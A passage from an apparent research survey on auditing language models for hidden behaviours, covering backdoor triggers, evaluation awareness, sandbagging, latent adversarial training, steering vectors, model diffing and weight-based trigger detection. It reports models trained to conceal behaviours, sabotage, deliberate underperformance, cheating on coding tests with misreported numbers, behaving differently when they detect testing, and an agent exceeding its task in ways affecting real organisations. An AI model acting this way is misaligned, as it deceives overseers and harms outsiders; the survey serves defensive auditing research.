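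Other tools distracted the agent. One altered the target's activations to make it more honest, but the target often confessed to faults it did not have. In runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Compared with chat alone, the honesty tool lowered the success rate on one group of models by 11 percentage points, and Petri lowered it by 5. Most of Petri's standard scenarios concern sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours, so these results are not a fair test of Petri in general.

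The agent also had trouble forming the right hypothesis from the evidence. On the model that wrote code to fit the tests, the sparse autoencoders showed features about programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for that behaviour. When another model became more and more cheerful during a conversation, Petri's summaries described the change directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

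These failures may reflect the agent's limits as much as the tools'. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less scaffolding. The tools might therefore rank differently with a stronger agent, and white-box tools could gain the most because their raw output is long and hard to interpret.

### How the training method changed the difficulty

Half of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the rest from invented documents about a model that behaves that way. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO, which trains on both good and bad examples.

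Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and then had supervised training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and then had KTO training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the training method alone more than halved the success rate.

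The training also affected which tools helped. Text continuation worked especially well on models that had learned from documents, probably because it resembles the way they learned. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tool sets did worse than chat alone, and none raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested tools only on the easiest group might choose several that would be useless on the hardest.

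### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviours closely resemble deliberate tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues note that an attacker can create a trigger by corrupting a tiny part of a model's training data. The organisers of the 2024 contest planted their triggers the same way, although they corrupted a much larger share of the data. A skilled attacker might hide a trigger better than the researchers did. Straznickas and colleagues mention theoretical work suggesting that some planted triggers could be impossible to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions, but Maloyan and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only for toy models.

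There is also some evidence that methods tested on planted behaviours can find natural ones. Anthropic used its auditing agents on Claude 4 before release, and they found several behaviours that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into what the company calls "spiritual bliss". Nobody can calculate what share of the model's natural behaviours the agents missed, because there is no complete list of them.

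A planted behaviour can be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Training on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model's activations, while a behaviour that develops throughout training may leave more scattered traces. Models can also reproduce their training material, as the AuditBench models did when they wrote messages attributed to Anthropic researchers. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that their sabotaging models admitted their aims partly because of how those aims were trained into them. Those models also sabotaged some work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

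Planting a behaviour can also introduce unintended ones. The error that Sheshadri and colleagues corrected had taught some models to continue past the end of their replies and write the user's next message. In the worst case, this happened in 66% of replies in a targeted test, and retraining reduced the rate to under 1%. An auditor who notices such a side effect may realise that someone has altered the model but still not know what the planted behaviour is.

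In other ways, planted behaviours can be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a red team can train a model to underperform without ever reasoning about it, so an auditor who reads the model's written reasoning will find no sign of it. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might reveal it there, but it might also resist the retraining that restored the planted models' performance.

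The direction of the error also depends on the search method. A planted password gives no graded signal, so it is a hard test for gradient-guided search. Many of the natural behaviours in WeirdChat appear in some replies to many related prompts, which gives a search more signal to follow. But a tool that detects traces of recent training may do better on planted behaviours than on natural ones. Comparing the two methods on planted models alone could therefore favour the wrong one. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models from several training methods, since nobody knows which method produces models most like future ones.

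Researchers can also test a method on natural behaviours that someone has already found, as Williams and colleagues did with calculator hacking. This avoids the side effects of planting a behaviour, but it uses only behaviours that people have already noticed, which are probably easier to find than the rest.

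## What makes a behaviour easy or hard to find

Suppose a model misbehaves when its prompt begins with three particular tokens, and its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, ways to fill the three positions. Whether a guided search can find the right one depends mainly on how its score changes when a guess is partly correct.

If each correct token raises the score, the tester can solve one position at a time. Each position takes at most 50,000 tests, one per token, so all three take at most 150,000. If a gradient ranks the correct token among the top 100 at each position, 300 tests are enough.

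If the score changes only when all three tokens are in place, each failed test rules out only one combination. The tester would need about 6 × 10^13 tests on average, or about 2,000 years at 1,000 tests a second. A gradient can't help, because the score of a wrong prompt doesn't depend on how close it is to the trigger. Reinforcement learning can't help either, because every prompt earns the same reward until one succeeds.

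Some cases fall in between. If the score first moves when two tokens are correct, finding that pair takes up to 50,000², or 2.5 billion, tests, and finding the last token takes only 50,000 more. Nearly all the tests are spent on the largest group of tokens that the tester has to guess without feedback.

Undirected sampling doesn't use feedback, so the number of draws it needs depends only on the probability p that an input from D contains the trigger. About 3/p draws give a 95% chance of a hit. If one user message in 100,000 begins with the three trigger words "happy birthday Grandma", about 300,000 draws are enough, even if a message with only two of the three words has no effect. If the trigger is instead a nonsense string and each correct token raises the score, a guided search would need at most 150,000 tests, but sampling user messages would never find it.

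The compute needed for sampling depends on how probable the trigger is under the input distribution D, and the compute needed for guided search depends on the graded signal. If a trigger has almost no probability and gives no graded signal, no method that works by trying inputs is likely to find it.

### How much signal a partial trigger gives

A trained network may respond slightly to part of a trigger even when its replies look normal. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained open-weight models to give a fixed hostile reply when a prompt contained all of k chosen strings. The training data also paired prompts containing only some of the strings with normal replies, to teach the models to ignore partial triggers.

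Kaneko then generated possible triggers with Piccolo, a white-box method that searches for text that makes a known reply more likely. Another model learned to recognise the trigger from these candidates and the target model's responses to them. With one or two strings, it needed no more examples than when learning from correct labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

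Piccolo could hardly have handled eight strings unless partial triggers affected the probability of the reply. By contrast, the gradient searches that Graham and colleagues tried never recovered a password of two or three words. Those searches targeted wrong answers in general, while Piccolo targeted one exact reply.

Testers rarely know the exact reply in advance. Xun and colleagues warn that results obtained with a specially designed graded signal may not carry over to real behaviours.

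### How many different inputs work

If each of the three positions accepts any of 100 tokens with similar meanings, a million phrases trigger the behaviour instead of one. The share of random three-token strings that trigger it rises from 1 in 1.25 × 10^14 to 1 in 125 million. Such strings are still rare, but ordinary text is likely to contain far more of them.

Broad triggers can also go off by accident. Kaneko tested three published ways of planting a trigger, based on sentence structure, writing style and a statistical pattern of words. On average, the models gave the planted reply to 76% to 89% of new prompts with the trigger, but also to 9% to 18% of prompts without it. At the 9% rate, a tester who sent 32 prompts without the trigger would have a 95% chance of seeing the planted reply at least once.

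When many inputs produce a behaviour, finding one of them is easier, but identifying the trigger that someone planted is harder, as the 2023 contest showed.

### Whether the tester can describe the behaviour

A description of the behaviour helps partly because it can supply a graded signal. The propensity bound and tilted decoding, for example, both rely on an instruction that describes it. If nobody has thought of the behaviour, the tester has to collect outputs and look for anything odd, which works only if the behaviour is common enough to turn up.

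A description of a behaviour also lets investigators search old records for it. Anthropic did this after four incidents in cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents was a check that the method worked, but it doesn't show that the method would catch other kinds of misbehaviour.

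### Whether the judge can recognise it

Some misbehaviour looks fine unless the judge checks it against other evidence. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes reading solutions that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. They were written by Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, and its explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had reported numbers different from the ones in its code, which a judge reading only the explanations would have missed.

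A judge that misses hits does more damage to a guided search than to sampling. If it misses nine hits out of ten at random, sampling needs ten times as many draws. If it always misses one form of the behaviour, a guided search gives low scores to the prompts that produce that form and moves away from them.

Some hidden behaviours are visible only across many replies. Suppose a model should recommend each of two equally good products half the time but recommends one of them 55% of the time. A judge that reads one reply at a time would miss this, because no single reply is wrong. The tester would need about 800 replies for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

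### Whether it needs a long conversation or real tools

Long conversations reduce the number of tests a tester can run. With 100,000 replies, a tester can try 100,000 single messages or 2,000 conversations of 50 replies each. If nothing turns up, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003% per message for the single messages and 0.15% per conversation for the long ones. Long conversations also take more computation per reply, because the model has to process the growing conversation. In a guided search, the score also arrives much later, and it is hard to tell which of the 50 messages mattered.

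A behaviour that would never appear in a chat can be common when the model has tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a plausible range of about 10% to 36%), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Forty-three runs were more than enough to find this behaviour, which single-message prompts could not have shown however many were tried.

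Testing with live tools can harm outsiders, so testers usually simulate the tools. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour in simulated versions of the test, so a simulation would have been enough to find it. It also found similar results in models from other companies. A simulation can still miss behaviour that depends on details it gets wrong, or on the model treating the tools as real.

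### Whether the model can tell a test from real use

If a model misbehaves only when it believes its actions are real, a test that it recognises as a test won't trigger the behaviour. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for suspicion that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readouts of the model's activations linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures depend on a judge model's interpretation of the readouts.

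A model's written output is a poor measure of whether it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model tested did best. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what the models would notice without being asked. The study does not cover the newest models.

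Models also recognise tests much more often than they mistake real use for a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of internal signs of test recognition, with rates of about 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive coding, and under 1% in real conversations.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. In a small experiment, peralice added one line to a task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, but Fable 5.1 still cheated in 53%, down from 57%. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

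Other evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which altering models' internal awareness of tests changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' study of reasoning models, in which statements about being tested had little effect on behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the effect.

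If a model recognises 80% of its tests, as Opus 4.6 did, and never misbehaves in those tests, only 2,000 of 10,000 trials without misbehaviour are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.15%, and even this assumes that the 2,000 trials are typical of real use.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. But it also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss misbehaviour just because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

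Replaying real conversations makes tests harder to recognise, but not impossible. Li and colleagues found that models judged text written by Claude to be more like real use than text written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained when the researchers had another model rewrite up to the last nine messages. A replayed conversation may therefore contain clues from whichever model wrote the earlier replies.

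### A trigger that no search can find

Wu and Hilton describe a limiting case, a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a code of 256 binary digits. The behaviour to find is one particular code. Computing the code for a given input is easy, but changing one letter of the input changes about half the digits unpredictably. An input with a nearly correct code is therefore no closer to one with the right code, so guided search has no graded signal to follow. Finding the right input would take about 2^256, or 10^77, attempts.

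However, the tester can easily estimate the probability of the code without running the model. The codes behave like random numbers, so each has a probability of about 2^-256.

Suppose instead that the model misbehaves whenever the code begins with a certain number of zeros. With 20 zeros, the probability is about 1 in a million, so 3 million random inputs would probably include a hit. With 100 zeros, the probability is about 1 in 10^30, and no search would succeed, nor would importance sampling, because it needs hits. The tester can still calculate both probabilities the same way.

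Hilton hopes that estimators could do something similar for models that behave well until their input indicates that the year is 2032. For example, a model might misbehave when three neurons all respond, each to a different detail of a news article. An estimator might detect this combination by examining the network, even if nobody knew what text would cause it. It might also handle an input distribution defined only indirectly, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, although nobody could produce such an input.

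*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, hidden triggers can be infeasible to find.

### How far this applies to ordinary training

The known cryptographic triggers need someone to design them. According to Kaneko, their makers set the model's weights directly, choose the function it computes, or tamper with the randomness used in training. Ordinary training does none of these, because it adjusts the weights to fit examples.

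Kaneko proves a limit on what an attacker can plant through the labels of training examples alone. If such training produces a model that reliably recognises a trigger, including in new prompts, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises it equally well. So an attacker can't plant a trigger this way if no efficient method can learn to recognise it from examples.

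An experiment illustrates this result using prompts that contained 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, the trigger was a number of at least 512 at a secret position. After training on 10,000 examples with the trigger, four models distinguished new prompts with the trigger from those without it 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's models did so 85% to 93% of the time. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and neither group of models did better than chance on new prompts.

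However, the proof assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger. A password of three exact tokens is easy to learn from examples but practically impossible to guess. The models that failed to learn the weighted sum had memorised many of their training examples, sorting them correctly 82% to 87% of the time. Training can therefore leave a model with many separate triggers and no rule connecting them, so finding one would not help a tester find the next.

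Triggers that require an exact phrase are probably less common in ordinary training than in deliberate tests. Researchers often make a trigger exact by training the model to reply normally to near misses. Ordinary data seldom contains such counterexamples, so a habit learned in one situation is likely to spread to similar ones. The patterns in the WeirdChat catalogue fit this account, since each covers many related prompts. But the catalogue contains only behaviours that a search found, so it can't show how many others have narrow triggers.

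Cryptographic limits on finding hidden behaviours matter most for models that someone may have tampered with. For ordinary models, the more pressing problem is that they may detect when they are being tested. A capable model can hide a behaviour without a planted password if it shows that behaviour only when it detects evidence of real use that testers find hard to fake.

The table shows how these factors affect the four families of search, assuming a competent judge except where noted. The entries are inferences from the evidence in this and earlier sections, since nobody has compared all four families on all these behaviours.

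| Kind of behaviour | Undirected sampling | Search by prompting a language model | Gradient-guided search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chance on many ordinary prompts | Yes: every reply is a new chance | Yes: can raise the rate, but may be unnecessary | Sometimes: worthwhile if plain sampling is too slow | Sometimes: worthwhile if the tester will reuse the searcher |
| Appears in a situation that users seldom mention but a tester can describe | Rarely: few prompts contain the situation | Yes: the searcher can write the situation | Sometimes: may find a different input that also works | Yes, if some early prompts score better than others |
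| Nonsense trigger, with a score that rises token by token | No: users don't type it | Unlikely: meaning gives no clue to the tokens | Yes: the gradient shortlists tokens | Unlikely: the searcher seldom writes nonsense |
| Exact password, with no credit for part of it | Only if users type it | Only if the searcher guesses it | No: the gradient carries no information | No: all rewards are equal until the first hit |
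| Behaviour nobody has described | Yes, if it is fairly common and the judge notices oddities | Sometimes: open-ended instructions may expose it | No: there is no score to follow | No: there is no reward to define |
| Behaviour the judge can't recognise | No: hits look like ordinary replies | No: the searcher gets misleading scores | No, unless the score doesn't depend on the judge | No: hits earn no reward |
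| Needs a long conversation or tools | Sometimes: each trial is expensive | Yes: the searcher can play the user and simulate tools | Unlikely: gradients don't pass through most tools | Sometimes: each reward is expensive |
| Appears only when the model believes the use is real | Sometimes: replayed conversations are hard to recognise | Sometimes: depends on how realistic the scenarios are | Unlikely: jumbled prompts look artificial | Sometimes: only if training also rewards realism |
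| Depends on a hash or similar code | No, unless many codes count as hits | No: the searcher can't work backwards from the code | No: near misses give no signal | No: near misses earn no reward |

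## Searching the model's activations and weights

A tester who can't find an input that triggers a behaviour can still look for the behaviour inside the model. With white-box access, the tester can alter the activations or weights until the behaviour appears, or compare them with those of a similar model and look for unexplained differences. Estimators such as QLD and GA-AMLS also extrapolate from internal values, but unlike several of the methods below, they require the tester to define the behaviour.

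### Why activations are easier to search than text

Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt contains a password of three tokens. Inside the model, one unit computes

h = max(0, c − 2),

where c is the number of password tokens in place. With up to two tokens in place, h is 0. With all three it is 1, and later layers raise the logit of the bad reply by 10h. A search through prompts therefore gets no signal. But if the tester adds a small amount to h directly, the logit rises at once, and the gradient leads straight to the behaviour. The tester never needs to know the password.

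Real models have thousands of activations for each token, and the tester doesn't know which ones matter. But a gradient method can adjust them all at once by tiny amounts, without rounding the result to whole tokens. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) add in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that activations represent concepts in a compressed and abstract form, so one change to them can correspond to many different inputs.

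However, the search can reach states that no input produces. In the toy model, real prompts set h to either 0 or 1. A tester could set it to 7, but the resulting behaviour could never occur in use. In the comments on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a post about one such search, a reader warns that the results may show how a network can be made to work instead of how it works now. Another points out that people can get even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, to output a chosen fact by optimising the embeddings of a prompt.

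### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training uses this kind of search to remove behaviours that nobody has found. Let f be the model's early layers and g the rest, and let the loss L measure how far an output is from the desired output y. Training chooses the weights to minimise

Σ max L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i), where the maximum is over all δ_i with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε.

For each ordinary training example x_i, the program looks for the small change δ_i to the activations that makes the output worst. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired output despite the change. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a recipe meant to stop models from leaking information. In this recipe, the program takes eight gradient steps to find each change, alters four layers spread through the model, limits the length of the change to 2, and trains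 for 60 steps.

Casper and colleagues planted eight triggers in each model they tested, then trained the models further on data without the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with random changes to the activations and with adversarial changes to the input (for text, to the embeddings). On an image classifier, latent adversarial training gave the best trade-offs between removing the triggers and preserving accuracy. On Llama 2 7B, with the same eight triggers, it did better than the input-based method on one training dataset and worse on another. Under some settings, all three methods made the model respond more strongly to its triggers.

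A later version did better by aiming at a particular kind of output. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applied it to five models in which Rando and colleagues had planted triggers that switch off refusals. Without using the triggers, the researchers trained the models to prefer harmless replies while altering their activations. This largely removed the planted behaviour from all five models, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point.

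With either version, the developer still doesn't know whether there was anything to remove. Researchers who planted a trigger can check the model by typing that trigger, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't. The training can also strengthen a trigger, so it is a precaution and cannot replace a search.

### Steering vectors that nobody aimed

The search can also stop before the training step and show the tester what the altered model does. The method in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* adds a vector θ to the activations at an early layer, such as layer 6, and chooses it to change a later layer, such as layer 10, as much as possible. One version maximises

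Σ ‖h_t(θ) − h_t(0)‖², summed over the tokens t, with ‖θ‖ = R,

where h_t(θ) is the later layer's activations at token t after the change. The formula contains no description of a behaviour. Each run starts from a different random vector, and the program can require every new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones, so that they bring out different behaviours. If R is too small nothing happens, and if it is too large the model writes gibberish.

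To test the method, the researcher trained two small Qwen models to solve arithmetic problems step by step, with two exceptions. If the first sum was 0 + 0, the model said it loved cheese, and if it was 0 + 1, it repeated a hateful phrase. The researcher then computed 100 vectors for each model from a single ordinary problem. In one model, three vectors brought out the hateful phrase and two brought out the statement about cheese. In the other, two brought out the phrase and one brought out the statement. Most of the rest produced clumsy arithmetic, sometimes mixed with botany or street directions. An auditor would have to read all 100 replies, but that is much less work than guessing the trigger.

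The researcher tuned the settings by hand, which is harder when the answer is unknown. The method also found no vector that exposed a subtler behaviour in another model, which swapped addition and multiplication in its working when the first sum was 4 + 2. A coding agent inserting a security flaw is more like this swap than like a sudden speech about cheese.

A faster version, in the same researcher's *Deep Causal Transcoding*, computes 512 vectors for a model with 7 billion parameters in about 30 seconds. Researchers can also use known planted behaviours to decide where to look. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found internal features that recur across several kinds of planted behaviour, and strengthening them brought out the behaviours on ordinary prompts. This method could miss a behaviour that works differently from the known ones.

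### Adding random noise

Random changes are much easier to make than optimised ones, but they rarely align with a particular direction. In a 4,096-dimensional activation space, a random vector of length R typically has a component of only R/64 along any given direction. In the post on steering vectors, random vectors of the same length as the useful ones mostly just changed the wording of the model's reply.

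Noise is more promising when the tester wants to disrupt a mechanism, such as the one a model needs to hold back an ability when it deliberately underperforms. Noise normally makes a model worse at a task, but if it disrupts that mechanism before it damages the ability, the score goes up. Haselhorst and colleagues cite work by Tice and colleagues in which noise in the weights or activations brought out suppressed abilities. They note that the tester must already suspect which ability the model is hiding, since the sign is a higher score on a test of that ability.

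### Amplifying the difference from an earlier version

Developers usually keep the version of a model from before its latest training. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates what that training changed. Both versions process the same text, and the program draws each token from the logits

after + α(after − before).

Suppose an odd token's logit was 12 below the usual token's before training and is 9 below it afterwards. Amplification with α = 1 applies that change of 3 again, which narrows the gap to 6 and raises the odd token's probability from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 400. Pernice and Aranguri's logit path extrapolation uses mixtures that lie between two models, while amplification continues past the later one.

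Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model gave a harmful reply to an unrelated question about a marriage once in 10,000 tries, and amplification raised this to 1 in 30. In another test, a small OLMo model that was 5% of the way through a training run refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 tries, while the amplified model complied once in 25. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied once in 100 tries, so amplification had revealed the behaviour early.

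Amplification also exposed a sleeper agent's planted behaviour without the trigger. On ordinary prompts, the hateful phrase appeared in 1 reply in 5,000 before amplification and 1 in 50 after. This worked because the planted behaviour leaked slightly into ordinary replies. Amplification might reveal nothing in a model that showed the behaviour only when triggered. It also can't reveal a behaviour that both versions of the model share to the same degree, because the subtraction cancels it. Goodfire warns that the amplified rates overstate how common a behaviour is.

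Later work applies the same idea to the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction of the change that training made to each weight matrix, which helps to isolate planted behaviours. However, in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model that simply compared two models' replies did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* lets an agent write its own prompts to find and check differences, so each difference it finds comes with a real input.

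### Unlocking an ability by fine-tuning

A password-locked model shows certain abilities only when its prompt contains a password. Researchers build such models to learn whether tests can detect hidden abilities. According to *Password-locked models*, a post on work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, testers greatly underestimate these models' abilities when they rely on prompting, and sometimes when they use reinforcement learning.

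Fine-tuning can bypass the password. The tester trains the model on a few correct solutions without the password, then measures its score on new problems. If 20 solutions raise the score from 3% to 60%, the model probably had the ability already, because so few examples could hardly teach the whole subject. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a few examples revived abilities that earlier training had suppressed. Taylor and colleagues restored a sandbagging model's performance with one correct answer, but the same training sometimes improved their harmless models too. The tester should therefore run the same training on a comparable model that lacks the suspected ability.

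The tester needs correct solutions to train on, which may not exist for the hardest tasks. Steering vectors can be trained without these solutions, but they recovered less of the model's performance in one test. In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, the best vector raised a locked model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 3% to 23%, which was 32% of the performance that had been locked away. Choosing the best vector still required an answer key.

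Fine-tuning is suited to finding hidden abilities but not hidden tendencies. If a tester trains a model on examples of sabotage and the model then commits sabotage, the training may have created the tendency.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It compares the suspect model with a publicly available model that the tester believes is clean.

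1. The program runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations.
2. It fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce those activations.
3. It runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts and scores each prompt by how much their activations still differ.

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The difference between the two models' activations should be large for prompts that contain the trigger or have a similar meaning. The score is the sum of 1 − cos(a, r) over the layers, where a and r are the two models' activations at each layer and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction.

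One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. None of the test prompts contained that exact trigger, but prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess the trigger.

The team used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing the triggers, and it also judged which groups were relevant to each trigger. The table shows how well the method ranked the relevant groups, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

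| Suspect's behaviour | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Repeats a hateful phrase after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice tests without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Possible political censorship (DeepSeek-7B) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The result for cheating is less impressive than it looks. The team had specified a few groups close to the triggers, and the cheating model was trained almost entirely on tasks like those in its one relevant group. Any training on such tasks might have produced the difference.

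The method is weakest when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other prompts have a similar meaning. It found the underperforming model through the multiple-choice format, not the password. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method produces a ranked list of prompts that a person still has to interpret.

Methods that look for unusual activations may miss some triggers. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after three Latin words. The trigger partly reused the components that normally control the output language, so the resulting activations may not look abnormal. Activation matching might still detect French processing on an English prompt, since it compares two models on the same text, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not include such a model in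 their study.

### Reading trigger tokens from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that never runs the suspect model. It assumes that training a model to detect a token changes the early layers in a way that affects that token more than others. The auditor needs the suspect model's base model and about six ordinary fine-tuned versions of that base.

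Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in one of the ordinary versions. Let x_k be the activations that normally enter that matrix when the base model reads token k. The program computes

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_k‖ over the matrices that read the token at a given layer,

then converts it to a standard score,

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity among the ordinary versions. It takes each token's highest z over the early layers and returns the token with the highest score, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

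The method needs the standard score because fine-tuning strongly affects some tokens regardless of the training data. Without the standard score, the rankings for two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. In a small comparison, the method found the trigger in all three models with the standard score and in none without it.

Khilar trained models to answer questions about capital cities, but to agree with the user's wrong suggestion if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For that phrase, the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It found a token from the trigger in all eight tests on SmolLM2-360M, all six on GPT-2-medium and all six on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar reports the Qwen result separately because that model learned the task poorly. The embeddings stayed fixed during training, so comparing embeddings, which helped contestants in 2024, would have found nothing.

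These are very small models with one artificial task, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean and tampered models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only modestly better than chance at 7 billion. Khilar shows that someone who knows the method can suppress the signal without weakening the planted behaviour.

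### Confirming a result with a real input

Each of these results is a lead, which the tester checks by looking for the behaviour in the unmodified model's replies to real prompts. This is easiest after amplification, because the prompts are already real and the tester only has to remove the amplification and draw more replies. The sleeper agent's phrase appeared in 1 ordinary reply in 5,000, so the tester would need about 15,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it.

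After activation matching, the tester can have a language model write many prompts like those at the top of the list, then read the suspect model's replies. A token read from the weights narrows the search in a similar way. A list of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion ordered pairs, but only 50,000 of them end in "ledger". The tester still has to run these candidates, because a trace of the trigger can remain after the behaviour is gone. One of Khilar's Qwen models still contained a recoverable trigger although the planted behaviour no longer worked.

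A steering vector is harder to confirm because it has no accompanying text. The tester can use gradient-guided search to look for a prompt that produces similar activations, much as Graham and colleagues optimised prompts against a classifier trained on activations. In the comments on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, one reader proposes this search and another calls it a weak test because searching over tokens is so flexible. Any prompt it finds should therefore also be plausible and still work when reworded.

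An internal feature that responds to a trigger may not cause the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied the same family of language-switching models. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Others controlled the switch, and adding one of these made the larger model continue up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French. A tester should try both removing and adding a feature before deciding that it explains a behaviour.

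If no real input reproduces a behaviour found by altering the model, the trigger may exist but be too hard to find, no input may be able to produce the altered state, or the alteration may have created the behaviour. Applying the same method to control models helps distinguish the last possibility from the other two. Suppose an alteration brings out a behaviour in 80% of models that have it and 40% of models that don't. A positive result then raises the probability that a model has the behaviour from 10% to only 18%. A specific and irrelevant reply, such as praise for cheese in the middle of an arithmetic problem, is stronger evidence than a harmful answer, because the alteration may simply have broken the model's refusals.

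The tester should report an unconfirmed lead as a suspicion, without a hit rate. If the possible harm is serious, the developer can keep searching, retrain the model or monitor for similar activations while the model is in use. The steering post proposes this monitoring but does not test it. But if fine-tuning unlocks a hidden ability and the controls show that the examples did not teach it, the developer should treat the model as having that ability even if nobody finds the password, because anyone who can fine-tune the model could unlock it too.
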